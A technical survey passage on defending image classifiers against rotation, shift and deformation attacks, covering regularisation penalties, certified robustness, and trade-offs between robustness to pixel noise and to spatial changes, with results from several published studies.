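Suppose a network with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 for the upright picture and 0.51 for the rotated one. Both predictions are correct, and the ordinary loss on the rotated picture is 0.67. The divergence between the two predictions is 1.57, so adding the penalty with a weight of 1 more than triples the total loss. Training then strongly pushes the network to predict the correct label as confidently for the rotated picture as for the upright one, which makes a slightly worse rotation less likely to change the label.

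In their theoretical argument for the penalty, Yang and colleagues assume that the pictures fall into separate groups, each containing the allowed versions of one scene. They prove that the network with the lowest worst-case loss then gives the same output throughout each group. If its outputs within a group differed, replacing them with the single output that is best on average would lower the worst-case loss. The proof requires a network flexible enough to represent any such function and does not show that training will find the function with the lowest worst-case loss, so the support for the penalty comes mostly from experiments.

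| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: grid | House numbers: clean | House numbers: grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst of 10, with the penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

The house numbers come from SVHN, a dataset of digits in street photographs. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed about 22% of the errors that remained after worst-of-10 training. The best result, 78.93%, came from a variant that used the five-step gradient search. With only one random rotation and shift per picture, a penalty of this kind still gave 73.50%, which was higher than worst-of-10 training without the penalty and took less computation.

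Yang and colleagues checked some networks on a finer grid of 7,500 combinations. For worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28%, and with a related penalty it fell from 75.89% to 74.58%. The standard grid therefore overstates these networks' robustness, but only by a percentage point or two.

A designer can also build symmetry into the network rather than relying on training. G-ResNet44, whose layers treat an image the same way when it is mirrored or rotated by a multiple of 90°, kept only 16.85% accuracy under the grid attack on CIFAR-10 with standard training, and 71.64% after training on random rotations. The attack rotates images by at most 30°, which the built-in symmetry doesn't cover.

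Yang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the attacker's rotation and shift so that the system could undo them before classification. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.84% when the system moved the attacked picture back, which blurred it again and lost more of its border. Accuracy was 84.31% when they instead subtracted the estimate from the attacker's movement and moved the original picture once, but a real defender has only the attacked picture.

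### Penalising sensitivity to movement

A rotation and a shift together have only three parameters, so ten draws cover the possibilities tolerably well. A deformation with one arrow per pixel has thousands, and random draws will hardly ever come near the worst one. Xia and Li therefore penalised the network's sensitivity to movement directly:

$$L(x,y) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{v} L\big\|_2^2 ,$$

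where $v$ is the deforming field and the gradient is taken at the undeformed picture. This gradient has the same form as ADef's vectors $\alpha(p)$, with the loss in place of the difference between two scores. The penalty therefore shrinks the quantity that an attack like ADef exploits.

For a small deformation, the loss can rise by at most about $\|\nabla_v L\|_2$ times the size of the deformation field. An older method, input gradient regularisation, penalises sensitivity to pixel values instead. It also limits the effect of a deformation, but more loosely, because it penalises sensitivity in flat areas, where moving pixels doesn't change the image.

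Xia and Li tested the defences with four attacks. The single-step and multi-step attacks are deformation versions of FGSM and PGD with a fixed budget. The optimisation attack is a version of stAdv. The gradient-free attack uses an evolution strategy, which changes the arrows at random and keeps the changes that work. The table shows accuracies in percent for VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. For the two gradient penalties, it gives results for the middle of the three weights Xia and Li tried.

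| Defence | Clean | Single-step | Multi-step | Optimisation | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 38.5 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 6.2 |
| Training on ℓ∞ noise | 80.8 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| Penalty on sensitivity to pixel values | 84.0 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| Training on deformations | 82.8 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 48.6 | 57.7 |
| Penalty on sensitivity to movement | 82.5 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
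| Both of the last two | 81.7 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 76.5 | 63.2 |

Training on deformations protects better than the movement penalty against the multi-step attack, which resembles the one used in training, but the penalty protects much better against the optimisation attack. Xia and Li suggest that the trained network has partly overfitted to the multi-step attack, while the penalty is not tied to any particular method of searching for deformations. Combining the two gives the best result against every attack tested.

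The optimisation attack may make the movement penalty look more protective than it is, though. The attack has no fixed budget and weighs the deformation's size against the loss, as stAdv does. If a network's loss rises slowly, the increase may be too small to offset the size of the deformation, so the optimiser may settle for a small deformation that doesn't change the label, even if a larger and still inconspicuous one would. The gradient-free attack weighs size against loss in the same way. Against the multi-step attack, which has a fixed budget, the movement penalty is only 0.3 points better than training on noise.

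The noise-trained network's 60.1% accuracy is surprisingly high, given that stAdv left similar CIFAR-10 networks with 5% to 9% in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues. The likely reason is the deformation budget, which Xia and Li set to 0.01. They worked in PyTorch, whose resampling function places the edges of a picture at −1 and 1. If they used those units, 0.01 is 0.16 pixels on a CIFAR-10 picture. At an edge within the picture where values change by 0.2 per pixel, moving that far changes a value by 0.032, or about 8/255, which is the noise budget used in training. Noise training may therefore protect well against deformations this short and still fail against longer ones.

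The gradient-free evolution strategy lowered accuracy further than the multi-step attack did on all three networks, by 4 points on the undefended network, 18 on the noise-trained one and 9 on the deformation-trained one. One would expect this pattern if noise training hides gradients from deformation attacks (gradient masking). But the two attacks have different limits, so the gap could also mean that the evolution strategy moved pixels farther.

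### Certificates for deformations

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. One way to get a certificate is to compute the range of values each pixel could take under any allowed deformation, then propagate these ranges through the network.

The row of five pixels from the worked example of ADef illustrates the certificate. The values rise by 0.25 per pixel, the three middle pixels have weights of 1, −1 and 1, and the score is −0.1. If no arrow may be longer than $\delta$, each middle pixel can change by at most $0.25\,\delta$. The score can then rise by at most $0.75\,\delta$, so the label cannot change when $\delta$ is below 0.133 pixels. ADef needed arrows of exactly that length, so no larger bound would hold in this example.

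If neighbouring arrows may differ by at most 0.1 pixels, the attacker can no longer move the middle pixels in opposite directions. The largest rise is then $0.25\,(\delta + 0.1)$, and the label is safe up to 0.3 pixels. Requiring deformations to be smooth can therefore make a certificate much stronger.

Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) developed certificates of this type for real networks in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*. They enclose the possible pixel values in a convex region, which is slightly too large but easy to compute with, and pass it to a program that verifies neural networks. They can also include a limit on the difference between neighbouring arrows. However, the error tends to grow from layer to layer. If two units both copy a pixel whose value lies between 0.2 and 0.4, their difference is always zero, but a method that tracks only the two ranges gives a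 range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. After many layers the ranges may be too wide to prove anything, even if the network is robust.

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It turns the voting defence into a proof. Suppose the system turns the picture by every angle between −30° and 30°, and the network gives the correct label for 90% of them. If an attacker first turns the picture by $r$ degrees, the system votes over a window that has moved by $r$. The new window shares all but $r$ of its 60 degrees with the old one, so the correct label loses at most $r/60$ of the votes. It keeps its majority as long as

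$$0.9 - \frac{r}{60} > 0.5,$$

which means for every rotation of less than 24°. In practice the system estimates the vote from a random sample, so the certificate has a small, known probability of being wrong.

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) applies smoothing both to whole deformation fields and to a few parameters such as an angle. On ImageNet it reached a certified accuracy of 39% for rotations of up to 10° in either direction.

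The simple proof above assumes that turning a picture twice is the same as turning it once by the sum of the angles. This is only approximately true with real pixels, because each turn interpolates the colours again. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by testing many closely spaced angles and proving a bound on how much the picture can change between them. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 30.4% for rotations of up to 30°.

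After worst-of-10 training, the ImageNet network of Engstrom and colleagues kept 61.06% accuracy when the grid search used only rotations, also of up to 30°. The networks and test procedures differ, but the gap is consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's remark that certified bounds are much weaker than the robustness adversarial training appears to achieve. A finer search could lower the 61.06%, which comes from testing 31 angles 2° apart, but no attack within that range can lower the certified 30.4%, because it covers every angle in the range.

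## Must robustness to one kind of attack reduce robustness to another?

Training against pixel noise made Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network much more vulnerable to shifts. This could be an accident of training, or resistance to noise and to shifts could be incompatible for any classifier. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the two are incompatible, or very nearly so, in an artificial classification problem, which they adapted from one that Tsipras and colleagues had used to show a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to noise. Researchers disagree about how much this explains about real pictures.

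### One strong feature and many weak ones

The problem has two equally likely labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The classifier sees $d+1$ numbers, which play the part of pixels:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The strong feature, $x_0$, usually equals the label. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1. Since $\eta$ is tiny, a single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but there are very many of them.

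If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, then $\eta = 0.02$. When the label is +1, the sum of the weak features has mean 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and standard deviation $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. The sum is positive unless it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

Suppose an attacker may change every number by up to $2\eta = 0.04$, which is an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Subtracting 0.04 from each weak feature moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. This attacker can lower $x_0$ only from 1 to 0.96. A second attacker, with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2, can change $x_0$ from 1 to −1 but can lower the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

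| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 | ℓ1 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | p₀ | p₀ | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The model also fits one pattern in Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST experiments, where training on $\ell_1$ noise protected against $\ell_2$ noise and vice versa, but neither kind of training protected against $\ell_\infty$ noise. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.1 can flip $x_0$ but can lower the sum by at most 110, so the second classifier is still 82% accurate. A classifier that relies on the weak features therefore resists both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ noise at these budgets.

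### Why no classifier resists both

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules this out. For every classifier $f$, with $S_\infty$ the $\ell_\infty$ set of budget $2\eta$ and $S_1$ the $\ell_1$ set of budget 2,

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{avg}}_{\text{adv}}(f; S_\infty, S_1) \ge \frac12 .$$

The left-hand side is the average of the error rates under the two attacks. A classifier that always outputs +1 has an error rate of exactly 1/2 under each attack, so no classifier has a lower average error rate than one that ignores its input. If an attacker picks the worse attack for each input, the error rate is at least this average, so union accuracy can't exceed 50%.

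The proof uses inputs that could have come from either attack. For simplicity, let $x_0$ always equal the label before the attack. Suppose the classifier receives an input with $x_0 = +1$ and weak features that add up to about −200. It may have started as a +1 whose weak features the $\ell_\infty$ attacker reversed, or as a −1 whose strong feature the $\ell_1$ attacker flipped. The two cases have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier cannot distinguish them. If it answers +1 to 90% of such inputs, it is correct on 90% of them under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 10% under the $\ell_1$ attack. The same holds for inputs with the signs reversed, so the accuracies under these two attacks always add up to 100%.

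Tramèr and Boneh call two attack types "mutually exclusive perturbations" if every classifier has an average error of at least $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of labels. With two labels, this bound is 50%, the error rate of guessing. With ten labels, it is only 10%, while guessing has an error rate of 90%, so the definition captures the intended idea, that no classifier does better than guessing, only for two labels.

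### Moving the strong feature

For rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let $x_0$ vary slightly around $y$, with standard deviation $1/\alpha$. The weak features are interchangeable, so the attack matters only because it can move $x_0$ to one of $N$ places. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 places.

An attacker can easily fool a classifier that uses only the value in the usual place of $x_0$ by moving one of the other 48 values there. About eleven of those values typically lie between −0.5 and −1.5, even when the label is +1. A classifier that ignored all 49 places and added up the remaining weak features would still be 97.7% accurate in the example. No shift could affect it, but the $\ell_\infty$ attack would reverse its predictions.

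A third option is to add up the values at all 49 places, which gives the same result wherever $x_0$ ends up. But the other 48 values vary so much that this classifier is only 61% accurate without an attack, and the $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces its accuracy to 50%.

Theorem 2 states the limit for every classifier:

$$\mathcal{R}^{\text{avg}}_{\text{adv}}(f; S_\infty, S_{RT}) \ge \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

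The reasoning is similar to that for Theorem 1. The noise attacker can turn a −1 into an input with $x_0$ near −1 and weak features typical of a +1, and the spatial attacker can turn a +1 into almost the same input by moving a value near −1 into the position of $x_0$. The inputs don't match exactly because the original $x_0$ is still among the other values. This difference is harder to detect when there are more positions, and the $1/\sqrt N$ term accounts for what remains detectable.

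$O(1/\sqrt N)$ means "at most some constant times $1/\sqrt N$", and the constant isn't 1. A constant of 1 would give a minimum average error of 0.357 for 49 places, but Tramèr and Boneh estimate the minimum numerically at about 0.425, for $\alpha = 2$ and at least 200 weak features. Two separate classifiers, one for each attack, would both have error rates below 10%.

This suggests that training against noise may have pushed the MNIST network towards features that noise can't reverse but a shift can move out of place. The explanation requires MNIST digits to have something similar to a single strong pixel, though not literally one.

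### Does the model describe pictures?

Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions of this sort are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with these distributions. That would explain why the networks are vulnerable without implying that every classifier must be.

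Even in the model, whether robustness to one attack rules out robustness to the other depends on the attack budgets. Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ budget falls from 0.04 to 0.03 and the strong feature, $x_0$, indicates the correct label 97.7% of the time. Tramèr and Boneh describe a classifier that gives $x_0$ a fixed vote of 3 for whichever label its sign indicates. The weak features together cast a vote that averages 4 for the correct label, with a standard deviation of 2. When $x_0$ is correct, the $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the weak vote by 6, so the total averages 3 + 4 − 6 = 1. An $\ell_1$ attack that flips $x_0$ also gives an average of −3 + 4 = 1. Under either attack, the total is still positive about 69% of the time. After accounting for inputs where $x_0$ was already wrong, union accuracy is about 67%. The classifier achieves this even with an $\ell_1$ budget of 3, but an attacker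 who can mix the two kinds of noise still reduces every classifier's accuracy to chance.

The model also puts all the strong evidence into one pixel. Suppose instead that the label sets a block of 10 by 10 pixels to +1 or −1, and that the block moves as one piece. A classifier can sum the 100 pixels at each of the 49 possible positions and output the sign of the sum with the largest absolute value. At the correct position the sum is 100 or −100, while a sum of 100 weak features has a standard deviation of 10. The $\ell_\infty$ attack changes any of these sums by at most 4, and the $\ell_1$ attack by at most 2. This classifier therefore resists both kinds of noise and the shifts. Objects in photographs also cover many pixels, so in this respect they are closer to the block than to $x_0$.

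People seem to cope with both added noise and spatial changes such as rotation. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) show rotated and shifted pictures with and without added noise, and remark that people can't tell the two versions apart. They didn't measure this, and an attacker can't compute a person's gradients to find the worst case. But if people can still recognise the objects, the pictures still contain information about the label that a classifier could in principle use.

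Rowe and colleagues also prove that, for nearly the same artificial problem, no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy when the attacker first moves $x_0$ and then adds noise. They point out that this limit may not apply to deep networks.

Real networks show that, for some pairs of attacks, robustness to one does not rule out robustness to the other. The CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained only on $\ell_1$ noise had an average accuracy of about 60% under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise, far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. Networks trained on noise and rotations together also do much better than guessing. In Kang and colleagues' ImageNet-100 experiments, moderate training against noise raised average robustness to six other attacks. A milder trade-off could still exist, in which gaining the last few percentage points of accuracy against one attack lowers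 accuracy against another.

### Noise and random rotations

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, argue that there is such a trade-off between robustness to worst-case noise and robustness to random rotations or shifts. They keep the strong feature and the many weak ones, but give the weak features a fixed pattern of positive and negative signs. Shifts disturb this pattern by moving the weak features, while the strong feature stays in place, like the centre pixel of a rotated picture. The best classifier for unshifted inputs is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate after any of the shifts.

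Let $p$ be the probability that the strong feature matches the label. If a classifier's accuracy under noise is at least $a$, then its accuracy under random shifts is at most

$$(1-a)\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.6$, a classifier with 40% accuracy under noise can have at most 90% accuracy under shifts. The limit is 75% for a classifier with 50% accuracy under noise, and 60% for one with 60%.

In Kamath and colleagues' model, both kinds of robustness can be high if $p$ is high, so their conclusion that this is impossible is too strong. No classifier's accuracy under noise can exceed $p$, but a classifier that reads only the strong feature achieves $p$ under both noise and shifts. If $p$ is 0.95, this classifier is 95% accurate under both. The theorem limits a classifier severely only when the strong feature is unreliable, because any further accuracy then has to come from weak features that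 noise can reverse. This conflict is mainly between resisting noise and being accurate at all. In the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theorem and the gradual trade-off they measured.

In those experiments, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, networks trained on larger random rotations changed their labels less often under rotation but more often under PGD. The average distance from a picture to the decision boundary also shrank. In the other direction, training on larger noise budgets made labels less stable under rotations and shifts. Here are the accuracies of three VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 180° in either direction and a noise budget of 8/255:

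| Training | Clean | PGD | Random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| Random rotations | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
| PGD | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |

The ordinary network had almost no robustness at this noise budget, so rotation training could reduce it very little. The loss appears only under weaker noise, such as a budget of 2/255. Training against PGD lowered accuracy under rotations by less than one percentage point, although it lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points. These results give little evidence of a strong conflict between robustness to noise and robustness to random rotations, at least for this network.

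Rowe and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks also suggest that the main cost of noise training is general accuracy. Clean accuracy was 93.68% with ordinary training and 86.36% after training against noise, but 95.46% after training against rotations and shifts. (Rotated and shifted copies may simply have served as useful extra training data.)

### Does invariance to shifts make a network fragile?

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, approach the conflict through the design of the network. Their simplest example has two images, one with a white dot (value 1) and one with a black dot (value −1), each on a grey background (value 0). An ordinary linear classifier can tell them apart by the value of the dot's pixel, so an attacker has to turn the dot grey to reach the decision boundary, which takes an $\ell_2$ change of 1.

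If a linear classifier must also give the same answer wherever the dot is, it has to weight all pixels equally. It can then use only the total brightness, which is 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the attacker can cancel the white dot's contribution by darkening every pixel by 1/784, or about 0.0013. The $\ell_2$ size of this change is $1/\sqrt{784}$, or about 0.036, and it would be smaller in a larger image.

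Singla and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that an infinitely wide shift-invariant network learns the same fragile rule. Real networks that didn't meet the assumptions behaved the same way.

But a shift-invariant rule can also be robust on this task. One such rule is to find the pixel that differs most from grey and check whether it is white or black. To defeat it, the attacker has to fade the white dot to 0.5 and darken another pixel to −0.5, an $\ell_2$ change of about 0.71 whatever the size of the image. That is 20 times the change that defeats the linear rule in the 28 by 28 image. So invariance leads to fragility here because of the particular rule that the network learns.

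The effect also appears on ordinary datasets. Singla and colleagues trained MNIST networks that differed only in how much padding surrounded the image, which determines how shift-invariant this type of network is. The share of pictures that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18% with no padding to 98% with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to noise. On ImageNet, the older AlexNet was less shift-invariant and more robust than the other convolutional networks. Vision transformers were also more robust than comparable convolutional networks. The ImageNet comparisons are weaker evidence than the padding experiment because the networks differ in many other ways.

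All these networks were undefended, and the MNIST attack was PGD with ten steps and one random start. The results therefore don't establish how much robustness an adversarially trained network would lose from invariance.

Singla and colleagues also found a case where invariance helps. They made one dataset of random patterns and another of waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a random pattern creates something new to learn. Shifting a wave produces only a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, which the dataset already contains. With 50 patterns per class, the average $\ell_2$ change needed to fool each network was:

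| Dataset | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Invariance made the network easier to fool on the random patterns and harder to fool on the waves. Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies bring the two classes closer together.

Work on other symmetries doesn't show a consistent trade-off either. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) found that networks with built-in rotation symmetry were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. That result doesn't establish whether such networks are more vulnerable to noise. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that convolutional networks with built-in rotation and scale symmetry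 had significantly higher adversarial accuracy than standard ones, without adversarial training.

The 2025 result comes from a different comparison than those of Kamath and colleagues and Singla and colleagues, so the findings may not conflict. Kamath and colleagues saw robustness fall as they trained on larger rotations, even in networks with built-in rotation symmetry. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* compares different network designs. Building in a symmetry could therefore improve robustness while heavy training on rotated pictures reduces it. A stronger attack could also shrink or reverse the reported advantage of built-in symmetry.

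### Better training and more data

In Tramèr and Boneh's model, the conflict is entirely in the data, so no training method can remove it. On CIFAR-10, at least part of it comes from the training. When Kamath and colleagues trained VGG16 on randomly rotated pictures with PGD noise at full strength from the start, it scored 32.79% under PGD and 53.69% under random rotations. They then tried a curriculum that starts with smaller rotations and weaker noise and increases both in stages. After a first round of training on rotations alone, the curriculum raised these scores to 37.16% and 63.04%, and clean accuracy from 54.60% to 66.58%. Both versions still fell well short of networks trained for only one of the two tasks. Since every measure improved, the first network wasn't at the limit of what is possible, and there is no reason to assume that the second one is.

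More data might help too, although Theorems 1 and 2 hold however many examples a classifier learns from, because the attacks make inputs with different labels statistically indistinguishable, or nearly so. When Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on two attacks at once, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data and lost accuracy only on new pictures. The two researchers suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they couldn't find features that resist both attacks. If such features exist but are hard to learn, a larger dataset could make them easier to find. The earlier research that Singla and colleagues review is inconclusive. One theoretical study found that robust classifiers need far more data than ordinary ones, and another found that extra data can sometimes reduce robustness.

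## Does training on several attacks at once solve the problem?

Training on pixel noise gives little protection against rotations and shifts, and training on rotations and shifts gives none against noise. A network trained on both attacks does far better overall than one trained on a single attack, but it usually resists each attack a little less well than a network trained only on that attack. An attacker who changes a picture in both ways at once can also undo much of the gain.

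### Max and avg training

With $n$ attacks $A_1, \dots, A_n$, every training picture has $n$ attacked versions. Tramèr and Boneh propose two ways to train on them. The "max" strategy uses only the version with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy uses all of them:

$$L_{\max} = \max_{i}\, L\big(f(A_i(x)),\, y\big), \qquad L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(A_i(x)),\, y\big).$$

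Suppose noise raises the loss on a picture to 2.0 and the worst rotation raises it to 0.5. Max training updates the weights on the noisy version alone, with a loss of 2.0. Avg training updates them on both versions, with an average loss of 1.25. If the loss on the noisy version later falls below the loss on the rotated version, max training switches to the rotated version.

The max loss corresponds to an attacker who picks the more harmful attack for each picture, so training with it directly targets union accuracy, while training with the avg loss targets the average of the separate robust accuracies.

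Both strategies run every attack on every picture, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used 10 gradient steps for $\ell_\infty$ noise and 20 for $\ell_1$ noise, so training on both took 30 steps per picture. Avg training also needs more memory, because the network trains on all the attacked versions together. With two attacks, Tramèr and Boneh had to halve the number of pictures per batch and double the number of training steps.

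Joint training also needs a fast, strong attack for each perturbation set. The standard form of PGD for $\ell_1$ noise changes only one pixel value per step, which makes it too slow for training. Tramèr and Boneh therefore designed an attack that changes many of the most influential values at each step.

### Noise and rotations

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on $\ell_\infty$ noise together with rotations and shifts, using the same budgets as in their single-attack networks. They tested 1,000 pictures from each dataset and used the grid search for rotations and shifts. The figures are percentages.

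| Trained on | MNIST: union | MNIST: average | CIFAR-10: union | CIFAR-10: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 0.2 | 45.8 | 8.7 | 40.0 |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Both, avg | 82.9 | 87.3 | 65.2 | 73.0 |
| Both, max | 83.8 | 87.6 | 65.7 | 72.4 |
| Target if nothing were lost | 91.4 | 93.0 | 71.0 | about 77 |

The last row describes a hypothetical network that resists each attack as well as the specialist for that attack. On MNIST, the specialists scored 91.4% under noise and 94.6% under rotations and shifts. The hypothetical network's union accuracy therefore can't exceed 91.4%, and it reaches that only if every picture misclassified under rotations and shifts is also misclassified under noise.

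Joint training raised union accuracy from almost nothing to 83.8% on MNIST and from 8.7% to 65.7% on CIFAR-10. Union accuracy fell short of the target by 7.6 percentage points on MNIST and 5.3 on CIFAR-10. The difference between max and avg training is too small to rank the two methods using 1,000 pictures.

The two attacks mostly fool the jointly trained networks on the same pictures. The max-trained MNIST network scored 89.6% under noise and 85.6% under rotations and shifts. If the failures were independent, its union accuracy would be about 77%, but it was 83.8%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

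Joint training on different kinds of noise also falls short of its target accuracy. On CIFAR-10, max training on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise gave a union accuracy of 61.1%, compared with a target of 66.2%. On MNIST, max training on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise gave 52.4%, compared with a target of 71.8%. Gradient masking caused part of the MNIST shortfall. The network's accuracy was 75.7% under PGD in the $\ell_2$ norm but 59.7% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack.

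### Two specialists instead of one network

Tramèr and Boneh warn that combining a network trained on noise with another trained on rotations may produce a system that resists neither attack. If the system averages their scores, for example, noise can make the network trained on rotations so confident in a wrong label that it outweighs the other network.

On CIFAR-10, rotating or shifting a picture leaves black areas at its edges, so a system could send pictures with such areas to the rotation specialist and all others to the noise specialist. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would achieve the best possible average accuracy, about 77% in the table, though not necessarily the best union accuracy. Their avg-trained network reached an average accuracy of only 73.0%, so some of the loss must come from the training rather than from an unavoidable conflict between the attacks.

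This shortcut would be a poor defence in practice. An attacker could shift the picture by one pixel, which sends it to the rotation specialist, and then add noise, which reduces that specialist's accuracy to 0%.

### Combined attacks

Union accuracy measures performance against an attacker who chooses one kind of change for each picture. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who mixes two kinds, using a share $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other, and who may choose a different $\beta$ for each picture. With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the attacker may rotate an MNIST digit by up to 6° instead of 30°, shift it by up to 0.6 pixels instead of 3, and add noise of up to 0.24 instead of 0.3.

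To search for such a combination, they drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced limits, ran the noise attack on each result and kept the worst one. They attacked the max-trained networks:

| Dataset | Attacks | Union accuracy | Accuracy under the combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ noise, rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise, rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
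| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise and ℓ1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Attacks that mixed noise with movement lowered the networks' accuracy by 21.2 percentage points on MNIST and 9.7 on CIFAR-10, although the attacker never had the full budget for both. Random draws can miss harmful rotations, so a more thorough search could lower these accuracies further. Attacks that mixed two kinds of noise lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points.

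Mixing noises has little effect, as one would expect if the network is nearly linear around each picture. In a linear classifier, halving the noise budget halves how much the noise can reduce the correct label's lead. Suppose that lead is 1.05, and that at full budget $\ell_\infty$ noise can reduce it by 1.0 and $\ell_1$ noise by 0.8. Half of each reduces it by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Every mixture reduces the lead by between 0.8 and 1.0, so none can change the label if the stronger noise can't do so alone. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for linear classifiers, an attacker who mixes two $\ell_p$ noises gains nothing over one who uses the more damaging noise alone, but strongly non-linear classifiers don't have this guarantee.

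Movement differs because a small part of the spatial budget can do all the damage. Theorem 4 proves this for linear classifiers in the artificial problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. The spatial budget there is the number of places, $N$, that the strong feature can occupy. Take $N = 49$, and suppose that:

- the correct label leads by 1.1,
- noise at full budget reduces the lead by 1, and
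- swapping the strong feature with one particular neighbour also reduces it by 1, more than any other swap would.

Neither attack succeeds alone, since each leaves a lead of 0.1. But the swap needs only two places, the feature's own and its neighbour's, so it uses 2/49 of the spatial budget and leaves 47/49 of the noise budget. The remaining noise reduces the lead by another 0.96, to 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86, and the label changes.

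The theorem shows that the mixed attack has a strictly higher error rate than the choice between the two attacks, provided all the weights are positive and the strong feature has the largest weight. It doesn't give the size of the difference. Real rotations don't swap single pixels, but their damage doesn't grow steadily with the angle either. The loss has many separate peaks, so a 5° rotation may do more harm than a 15° one. An attacker who finds such a peak at a small angle still has most of the noise budget left.

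### Both attacks at full strength

Rowe and colleagues object that sharing one budget limits the attacker unreasonably. Their attacker can use the full range of rotations and shifts and then add noise at the full $\ell_\infty$ budget.

They trained networks with TRADES in five ways. The version that combines noise and rotations takes the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, then runs PGD on the result. Another version randomly chooses, for each image, noise alone, rotation and shift alone, or both together. The tests used a grid of 300 rotations and shifts and Adaptive AutoAttack, a strong white-box noise attack. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest of the three TRADES penalties they tried.

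| Trained on | MNIST: union | MNIST: both at once | CIFAR-10: union | CIFAR-10: both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.01 | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The worse of the two (max) | 91.25 | 44.52 | 49.86 | 14.25 |
| Both at once | 88.25 | 58.21 | 38.62 | 19.40 |
| A random choice of all three | 90.33 | 61.74 | 49.17 | 35.33 |

Under the ordinary union attack, max training did nearly as well here as the specialists. The noise specialist scored 92.73% on MNIST and 53.01% on CIFAR-10 under noise, and max training fell short of those scores by 1.5 and 3.2 percentage points. These gaps are smaller than those Tramèr and Boneh found, so the accuracy lost to joint training varies. The networks, training methods and attacks all differed, so it's unclear why the gaps were smaller.

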